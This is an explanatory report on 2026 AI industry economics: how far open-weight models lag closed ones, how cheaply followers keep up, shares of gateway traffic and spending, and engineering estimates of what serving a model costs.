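The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measured it for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points.

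The estimated lag depends heavily on the definition of "not significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months.

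Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. The record had passed that level five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The stricter rule also fits the difference in scores better, because OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The choice of test also matters. Several evaluators examined GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the date when a closed model first matched GLM-5.2's score on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

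In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. A complete attack on one of the networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has far more of them.

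*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers science, maths and software as well as hacking.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
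| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 75% and the closed GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. PortBench may just be harder, which would leave more room for differences. But Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. It adds that closed developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves, which would also make the true lag longer.

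Evaluators disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's earlier measurement, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months, so the general lag seems to have grown slightly. AISI found that the lag in hacking was six to ten months for most of 2025 and then shrank. But it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden improvement that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with a newer model, GLM-5.3, leading the open-weight models. It uses different tests from AISI's, so the lag may not really have increased.

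All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. The second is a forecast that depends on how much computation and talent the follower can get. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean that an open model will match today's best closed model in four months.

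### How followers keep up

Followers stay this close with much less computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay discusses whether cleverness can make up for that gap.

Better methods can help labs that trail the leaders. DeepSeek, for example, found more efficient ways to handle memory and run reinforcement learning. But the leaders invent better methods too, and testing whether an idea works at scale takes many chips. The leaders also pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

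Copying an advance is quicker than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computation. DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the computation that one speculative estimate gives for o1. But a follower has to find out what works and then train a model for perhaps three months, while the leaders move on. The leaders can also copy the followers, most easily when the followers publish their models.

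The most effective shortcut is probably distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models has taken about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges, which by the essay's estimate could amount to 100 billion tokens.

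Distilled models lose much more capability when they are very small. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token and scores 97% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scores 94% and 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 84% and 34%. Small models retain skill at one kind of maths much better than broad scientific knowledge, so a follower that needs a model for one narrow task can save far more computation than one that wants a general-purpose model.

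The essay guesses that distillation makes a follower's computation go several times further across a broad range of tasks, though it describes the evidence as patchy. That would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The essay adds that distillation probably can't replace reinforcement learning, so followers still have to build their own practice problems and checkers.

### Does a short lag mean weak control?

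If open-weight models arrive only a few months behind, the leading developers seem to have little control over any fixed level of capability after that. Once copies of a model's weights have spread, its developer can't recall them or, AISI adds, improve their safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from a public website and running them on servers of its own choosing, without needing anything from Z.ai.

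Models behind the frontier are also good enough for a lot of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier models released a year earlier or less, so customers satisfied with last year's best model have little reason to fear a closed developer.

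The inference is much weaker for the newest capabilities. An average lag of four months means that at almost any moment a few firms have models that nobody else can run, and can decide who gets access. The clearest case is hacking, where AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems using the best closed models before attackers can get similar ability without safeguards. Four months is enough to matter for that work, and a laboratory using its own models to speed up research might benefit even more from the lead.

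The lag also depends on a few firms' choices. Leaders sell access to their models, and followers use this access to distill them. Epoch AI notes that leaders could restrict their most powerful models to selected customers, which would make catching up harder.

Followers choose whether to publish their models' weights. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that nearly all the leading open-weight models used to come from Meta, while those of the past year came from China. Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service, and Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights until it had finished safety work. If three or four Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag could double within a year, even if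 the number of firms able to train good models stayed the same.

A short lag is therefore decent evidence that several firms can train near the frontier and that some want to give the results away, but it does little to show that everyone else could do without those firms.

### What an entrant would have to spend

To join these developers, a new firm has to pay for research as well as final training runs. If final runs made up the same share of its research computing as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, a firm with a $25 million final run would need a research computing budget of $110 million to $260 million. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million on all their models over about a year.

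Denain and Wu found little evidence that followers need fewer experiments than leaders. If followers did, final training runs should take a larger share of their spending. That share was higher at MiniMax than at the other two firms, but it falls from 23% to about 12%, close to the others, if they exclude the training of Hailuo, MiniMax's video generation model. This overcorrects somewhat, because they couldn't also exclude the experiments behind Hailuo. Three firms are too few to settle the question, but followers seem to copy the leaders' results more easily than they avoid the leaders' research costs.

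Reinforcement learning changes what a new firm has to buy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to increase total training computation again with GPT-6. Chinese developers have also concentrated on post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

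This helps small firms in one respect, since they can download a base model and spend their money on post-training. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the same number of operations costs more. A new firm also needs many practice problems with reliable checkers, which developers don't release with the weights. When a capability comes from this kind of training, developers have an advantage over people who only run models, as the theory predicts, at least until a developer publishes the result.

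Building chips into larger clusters may also become more important. Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 came from longer training runs. Developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely, because a model that trains for too long is out of date by the time it's finished. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, growth in computation will either slow, which would help followers, or require more chips running at once, which would hurt them.

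### Training over the internet

Some developers hope to avoid giant data centres by pooling thousands of smaller machines over the internet. A large company could also link its own sites, but it would still control the training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes such a run, which would need about 10 gigawatts of power across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

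The main obstacle to pooling is slow connections, since chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step. A home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging one update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days at that speed. With 235,000 updates, the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

Researchers get around slow internet links by having machines communicate less. In DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the groups combine their changes, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold with a small loss in quality. The groups can cut traffic further by rounding the numbers they send or sending only the biggest changes. Pluralis, a company that works on decentralised training, splits the model so that no machine has to hold all of it. Its *Decentralized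 Training Looms* claims that no core technical obstacle remains, although it accepts that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre.

With these methods, going from one group of machines to eight loses about a third of the value of the computation. Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 groups implies that a run would need six times as much computation as a normal one.

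The results so far are modest. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on the ECI, well below GPT-4's 126. The largest projects of this kind have used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest ordinary runs.

Decentralised projects are growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

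Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the machines. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak, its network could have done a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about the size of GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Given these two cases, Epoch AI sees room for decentralised networks to grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. It expects them to produce larger open-weight models that trail the frontier, and notes that regulators who watch only large data centres would miss these.

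Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines much better than pre-training does. Each machine can generate attempts at practice problems alone, using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way, and generating attempts took four times as much computation as adjusting the weights. But the company started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had trained and published. It also ran the larger post-training job for the next version, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

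## Market data on who serves models

The best public figures on who serves models come from gateways, services that route requests to many models and hosts. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, publishes monthly figures from its AI Gateway. The gateway handles over 100 trillion tokens a month, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. OpenRouter is about seven times larger. It handled 164 trillion tokens a week in late September 2026, according to its head of insights, Peter Walker, in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026).

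### The shift on Vercel's gateway

Open-weight models handled 7% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times story. By September the share had passed 71%, according to Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter publisher that reproduced Vercel's chart.

At first, DeepSeek accounted for most of the rise. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) shows that Google led in April with 38% of tokens, followed by Anthropic with 26%, while DeepSeek had less than 1%. In May, DeepSeek's share jumped to 17%, although its share of spending stayed near 1% (Vercel, 2026). By July, DeepSeek had a quarter of all tokens, more than twice Google's share, and one cheap model, V4 Flash, accounted for nearly a fifth of the gateway's traffic. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google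 on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) traces most of Google's loss to consumer products such as personal assistants.

Spending moved later and by much less. The table combines Vercel's reports with press accounts of its later reports. The price column is calculated from the two shares beside it.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one | Anthropic's share of spending |
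|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later revised to 13% | Under 4% | Less than a third | 61% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About a tenth | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About a sixth | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | About an eighth | 64% |
| September | 71% | About 23% | About an eighth | – |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 account for almost all of July's increase in spending. Both are designed for agents, programs that work through long tasks in many steps, and customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. Vercel describes them as the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work that used to go to closed ones. It also found that demand for Kimi K3 was new, since use of Moonshot's older models hardly fell.

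Customers on the gateway spent roughly 30% more on closed developers' models in July than in June. The closed developers' share of spending fell from about 96% to 91%, but total spending grew by 37%.

Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) calculates shares of volume and spending by the company serving the tokens. It counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight, each serving its own models. A Kimi model run by an American host doesn't count as open-weight, and neither does Alibaba's Qwen. If Vercel kept this method in later months, the true open-weight share was higher than it reported.

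The rise from 7% to 71% mostly reflects customers moving from American developers to Chinese ones. In May 2026, the seven largest hosts in a weekly ranking by Vercel were Anthropic, two Google services, OpenAI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and xAI. All seven belong to developers selling their own models. Another company could take over serving DeepSeek's model if DeepSeek raised its price, but the ranking doesn't suggest that independent hosts had much of this traffic in the spring.

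Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures overstate what customers with negotiated discounts paid. It also revises earlier months as its data and methods change, so small movements in the table mean little.

### What the price difference means

In August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of the tokens customers bought and 14% of their spending, and closed models accounted for the rest. If 100 tokens had cost $100 in total, each open-weight token would have cost 25 cents and each closed one $1.95. An open-weight token therefore cost about one eighth as much as a closed one on average.

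The same method shows that the average price fell in August almost entirely because customers chose cheaper models, and Vercel reached the same conclusion about July. In July, an open-weight token cost 24% of the gateway's average price and a closed one 143%. If those prices had stayed fixed while the open-weight share rose from 36% to 56%, the average would have dropped by about 24%. TechCentral.ie reported an actual drop of 23.2% in August.

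Open-weight models accounted for about 60% of tokens and 26% of spending on OpenRouter in September. The average price was 14 cents per million tokens, which works out to about 6 cents for open-weight models and 26 cents for closed ones, so open-weight tokens cost a little under a quarter as much. Vercel's gap is probably wider because its customers buy so much from Anthropic, whose tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers in July.

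These ratios compare different models doing different jobs, and the effect of openness itself is hard to separate out. The price per token varies more within OpenAI's own range. In the first half of September, its expensive GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 27% of its tokens on Vercel's gateway and 71% of its revenue there. Its cheap Luna and Nano models handled more than twice as many tokens as those two for a ninth of the revenue, so each token cost less than an eighteenth as much. Small closed models can be very cheap too, though in July V4 Flash cost only about three-eighths as much as GPT-5-Nano.

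Customers mostly pay high prices when mistakes are expensive. In April, Anthropic received 87% of spending on back-office agents, which handle a company's internal paperwork and processes, but 26% of spending on consumer products. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of coding spending.

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it often fails. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, multiplies the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average. If its tokens cost one eighth as much as those of a closed model that always succeeds, and each attempt uses the same number of tokens, it costs half as much overall. PitchBook adds that this calculation favors cheap models, because a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it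 again. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the failures.

### Hosts and developers on OpenRouter

OpenRouter has much better data on independent hosts. It counts endpoints, each one model on one host, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash on CoreWeave. The number of endpoints serving traffic grew from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342 by the autumn. Walker's figures imply that at least 54 hosts were serving agents in September, compared with 35 in January. About 77% of requests went to models with more than one host, though some of these are closed models that several clouds resell.

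OpenRouter's figures separate the company that trained a model from the one that ran it. Chinese models processed about two thirds of open-weight tokens, or 40% of all tokens on the platform. Hosts headquartered in the United States served 44% of the tokens on Chinese models. Nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic therefore went to Chinese models run by American companies.

The top developer by tokens changed five times in eight quarters, and the leader's share fell from about 40% to 21%. Among open-weight models, according to the investor Tunguz, MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek, and then Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hy3 also competed for the lead.

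Prices for the same weights vary, but it is hard to tell by how much. Walker reports that for three popular open-weight models, customers paid 43% to 89% less than the list-price equivalent. That is 11 to 57 cents per dollar of list price, a fivefold range. Some of the range may reflect differences between the three models, which he doesn't name, but he adds that the host with the lowest list price was often not the cheapest.

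Caching explains a lot of this. An agent sends the same long context again at every step, and a host that has kept its earlier work on that text can charge a small fraction of the normal price for it. Only 2 of 35 hosts cached more than 90% of their agents' traffic in January, but 11 of 54 did by September. Agents accounted for about 131 trillion of OpenRouter's 164 trillion weekly tokens, so the total consists largely of text that models have already seen. Token shares are therefore a weaker measure of how much useful work open-weight models do.

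Having many hosts gives customers some protection when one fails. In samples of 60 million requests from early October, 92.8% succeeded on the first host and 96.9% after OpenRouter tried others. During one capacity shortage, the success rate at the 15 worst-affected hosts fell as low as 18%, but 97.3% of OpenRouter's requests still succeeded.

Having many hosts to choose from gives the gateway, OpenRouter, some power. By default, it used to send most requests to the host with the lowest input-token price. Its newer method also counts cache discounts, waiting time and the cost of retries, so a host can win or lose business when OpenRouter changes its formula. Google is moving into the same position with an agent that chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that whoever makes this choice for businesses owns the relationship with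 the customer.

### Beyond the gateways

Gateways handle a small and unusual part of the market. At 14 cents per million tokens, 164 trillion tokens a week comes to about $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. That is about 1% of the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Large companies are moving to open models too. Infostart reported that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models adapted with its own data, and aims to reach 70% within a year.

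Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices, can see some of what gateways miss, because it records which suppliers its customers pay. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of businesses that bought AI in June used model-serving platforms, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms give access to hundreds of models, including open-weight ones. Half of the businesses using them paid at least $248 per employee for AI that month, while the midpoint for all AI-buying businesses was roughly a twenty-third of that. Of the platforms' customers, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

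So in June, a small group of heavy users used open-weight models in addition to closed ones. Ramp can't see which model a customer ran on these platforms, and it misses open-weight models that businesses run on their own servers or on a general-purpose cloud. Its customers are also disproportionately fast-growing technology companies, so the share among ordinary businesses is probably lower.

Ramp's later figures do show a move towards cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reported that the price Ramp customers paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, and that frontier models' share of their use had dropped from 53% in early August to 45% in September. But 68 cents is still nearly five times OpenRouter's average. Gateway users seem unusually keen on cheap models, so 60% or 71% is a poor estimate of the open-weight share across all businesses.

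Investors' surveys reach larger companies but disagree with each other. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. It gave Anthropic 32% of enterprise usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, a combined 77%. It put closed models at 87% of workloads, with open models down from 19% to 13% in six months. The three leaders' combined share is also quoted as about 88%. That figure probably comes from a later edition of the same survey, in which case everyone who repeats it is relying on one small sample collected by an investor in Anthropic.

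In a later survey of chief information officers, a16z gave OpenAI about 56% of spending. This probably differs from Menlo Ventures' survey largely because Menlo included start-ups. On OpenRouter, the split between OpenAI and Anthropic also changed quickly. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that, among some 120,000 companies that use their tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September.

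| Source and period | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Enterprise usage, by survey | 32% | 25% |
| a16z, later survey | Enterprise spending | – | About 56% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | All gateway spending, at list prices | 61% | 12% |
| Ramp, June 2026 | Businesses that pay each company | 42% | 40% |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | Spending on these two companies only | About 50% | About 50% |
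| Vercel, October 2026 | All gateway spending | About 32% | About 15% |

OpenAI's share ranges from 12% to 56%, so no single row gives a definitive market share. The only finding common to all the sources is that these two companies receive a large part of what businesses spend on models.

### What independent hosts earn

Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, follows Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, three independent hosting start-ups that depend on open-weight models. Fireworks said in November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised, nearly twice OpenRouter's entire volume. Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion a day.

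These are companies' own claims, and Lambert calls all measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". He says Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-weight models, but he has not seen either break down usage by type of model.

At OpenRouter's price of 6 cents per million tokens, a host serving 40 trillion tokens a day would have revenue of roughly $900 million a year, and one serving 100 trillion would have $2.2 billion. Three hosts of the larger size would together bring in under $7 billion. The true figure could be well below or above that, since large customers may get discounts, and Fireworks may charge more for customised models or bill for them in another way.

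Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $67 billion a year. Patience puts OpenAI's annualised revenue closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion that newspapers had reported. Annualised revenue is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and the two companies count it differently. Neither has published audited quarterly accounts. Still, the three hypothetical hosts would earn only about 6% as much as the two developers, and the estimate would have to be off by a factor of several to change the conclusion that the hosts earn far less.

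OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on a few big customers. According to press reports on Anthropic's draft prospectus, two customers provided around a fifth of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of the year. That is about $3.3 billion, more than a host would earn in a year from serving 100 trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter's price. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of the two developers' enterprise revenue. Buyers that large can bargain over prices or move part of their work elsewhere, and Ramp found that the top 1% cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

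Hosts may find it harder to raise money than these volumes suggest. Yields on some bonds issued by CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, rose above 15% in October, when investors came to expect higher interest rates. Patience doesn't think CoreWeave is in trouble, because most of its orders come from the largest technology companies. In the same period, Lambda, another neocloud, secured a $1 billion loan, while Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator with $51 million of revenue, cancelled its stock-market listing. Patience thinks lenders are distinguishing between firms that have a contract with a creditworthy customer and firms that don't. If so, suppliers to the biggest AI companies will find it easier to raise money than small hosts that sell tokens to anyone, and some small hosts may have to sell their businesses or rent from those suppliers.

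### Whether the closed developers can hold their prices

Until August, closed developers, especially Anthropic, seemed to be keeping customers' spending even as usage moved elsewhere. Anthropic had received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway every month since December. In August, nine in ten teams using its expensive Claude Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model.

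By October, though, Anthropic's share of spending had halved to about 32%, Clubic reported from Vercel's November index. OpenAI had about 15%, slightly less than in June, so it can't have gained much of the share Anthropic lost. Open-weight models probably gained a good part of it, since their share had already risen by nine points between August and September. A change in how Vercel measures spending could also explain some of such a steep drop in two months.

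Customers of one gateway can switch faster than the market as a whole. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and its largest users, with more than ten million requests a month, regularly used an average of 35 models in April. Of the teams that moved on from a model, six in ten went to another developer. In 2025, by contrast, only 11% of Menlo Ventures' respondents had changed supplier in a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, down from about 147% the quarter before. Even on Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took just over 14% of October's spending, more than any other model, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026).

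Patience argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge because customers could switch to them, even if few do. The price war of 2026 fits this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper versions of their main models in September, and the businesses in Ramp's data were paying 41% less per token than in March.

Open-weight models limit the prices of the newest closed models much less. In June, while open-weight volume was growing fast, the price per token of closed frontier models on Vercel's gateway rose by about 12%. GPT-6 Astra reached the gateway on 3 September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Customers can switch to a cheap substitute once an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken about four months. Until then, the developer can charge what its most demanding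 customers will pay.

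## Engineering models of what serving costs

Open-weight models hold down closed developers' prices only if independent hosts can run them at a competitive cost. If a host's costs kept falling as it grew, two or three large hosts would get most of the business, however many firms had the weights. Engineers can estimate how much of a cost advantage larger hosts have, because the cost of an answer depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate, how fast they read their memory and how many customers share them.

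### How a server produces an answer

A server answers a request in two stages. It processes the prompt during prefill, then generates the answer during decode. During prefill, it also saves intermediate results for every token in a store called the KV cache. It reads the cache at each step of decode so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation from the start.

During prefill, each read of the weights serves thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. During decode, each read produces only one token per user, so the processors finish the arithmetic quickly and then sit idle until more data loads.

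Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The model has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips with fast connections between them, and it can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack reads them once for each token in an answer, which adds up to about 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, whether it is serving one user or 500.

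The rest of the work grows with the number of users. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, each user's cache takes up about 280 megabytes, and reading it at all 1,000 steps adds half a millisecond per user in total. The arithmetic takes about one millisecond per user for the prompt and another half a millisecond for the answer.

### Filling a rack

A server can overlap the two kinds of work by starting on the next group's prompts while the current group's answers wait on memory. The time to serve a group of B users is then roughly whichever total is larger, arithmetic or memory traffic:

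time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

The rack's output is the group's 1,000 × B output tokens divided by this time. The last column uses an assumed rental price of $144 an hour for the rack, or $2 per chip.

| Users served together | Time for the group | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 1,150 | $35 |
| 10 | 874 ms | 11,400 | $3.50 |
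| 100 | 919 ms | 109,000 | $0.37 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | $0.06 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 667,000 | $0.06 |

Serving a hundred users in one batch cuts the cost per token almost a hundredfold, because they share the cost of reading the model's weights. Adding another 769 users cuts it by a further factor of six. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and each extra user increases time and output in the same proportion, so everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. A host with enough traffic to fill a hundred racks pays the same per token as a host with one full rack.

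The formula is least reliable for a single user. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model: its weights are divided into groups, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. One user's tokens need only a small part of the 500 gigabytes at each step, so the rack should be much faster than the table shows. But a real rack loses time to communication and scheduling at every step, however many users it serves.

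To measure such losses, Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. That delay alone would limit a single user to about 200 tokens a second, a sixth of the figure in the table.

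Calibration also lowered the estimate for a full rack from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The lower figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest measured runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. Before calibration, the theory overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average, although its estimates were closer for the busiest runs.

Both of Epoch AI's figures for a full rack account for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. This roughly triples decoding speed when memory is the bottleneck, and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

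These corrections increase the number of users a rack needs. With the three losses included in the simple formula, and one step for every three tokens to allow for speculative decoding, the rack produces about 240,000 tokens a second with 869 users, 350,000 with 3,000 and 400,000 with 8,000. This rough reconstruction matches Epoch AI's figure and suggests that a real rack needs around 3,000 simultaneous requests to come within 15% of its lowest cost. If people had an assistant writing for them one minute in every ten, 3,000 simultaneous requests would take 30,000 people working at the same time.

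Fewer users are needed to fill a rack when their prompts are long, as with agents. The arithmetic that relates tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length, so it takes as long as memory traffic at a smaller batch size. With 25,000-token prompts, this crossover in Epoch AI's formula falls from 869 users to 130. Long prompts also make each answer much more expensive. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the same chips produce less than a third as many output tokens with 25,000-token prompts as with 8,000-token ones, and about a fortieth as many with 128,000-token prompts.

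Reasoning models have the opposite effect when they give long answers to short questions. The server has little prompt to process while it waits on memory, so the host needs more users to spread out the time spent reading the weights. In decoding alone, the fixed 868 milliseconds equals the time taken by the users' own memory traffic only at about 1,700 users, twice the crossover in the table. This gives busy hosts a bigger advantage, which counts against Ord's suggestion that long answers make the industry less like software.

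### The price of speed

Hosts don't always want the largest possible batch, because each user then gets tokens more slowly. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed of Z.ai's GLM-5 from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, so each token cost about 30 times as much.

This explains why faster service costs more even when the weights are identical. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" that runs Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times faster for 6 to 12 times the price. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found a similar trade-off for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary Nvidia servers. Going from 50 to 125 tokens a second raised the cost of a million output tokens from about 56 cents to $4.

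Large hosts have less of an advantage in fast service, because no host can spread its cost over a big batch of requests. A small host with one well-tuned server can provide it at about the same cost per token as a large one. According to SemiAnalysis, eight chips running GLM-5 with one specialised program produced 340 tokens a second for a single user, while the best result from a newer 72-chip rack with conventional software was 181. The specialised program can serve only one request at a time on each decoding server.

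### How many hosts can reach that scale

Patel and colleagues put the price of a GB200 rack at about $3.3 million. Renting three racks at $2 per chip-hour would cost $3.8 million a year, which is a lot for a start-up but little compared with the $110 million to $260 million of research computing that a developer might need to support a single $25 million training run.

Many firms also seem able to get enough traffic to fill their racks. OpenRouter handles about 23 trillion tokens a day. If its average request had 25,000 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 of answer, Epoch AI's calibrated figures imply that about 90 full racks could serve all of it. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, about 210 would be needed. Caching would lower these numbers and uneven demand would raise them. If an efficient host needs two or three racks, OpenRouter's traffic alone could support dozens of hosts, but not thousands.

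A host can't batch requests for different models together, such as Kimi and DeepSeek, because they use different weights. Many hosts can therefore serve popular models cheaply, but a model with a few dozen users is expensive to serve anywhere. A host with a long catalogue needs far more customers to fill its batches than one that offers two or three popular models.

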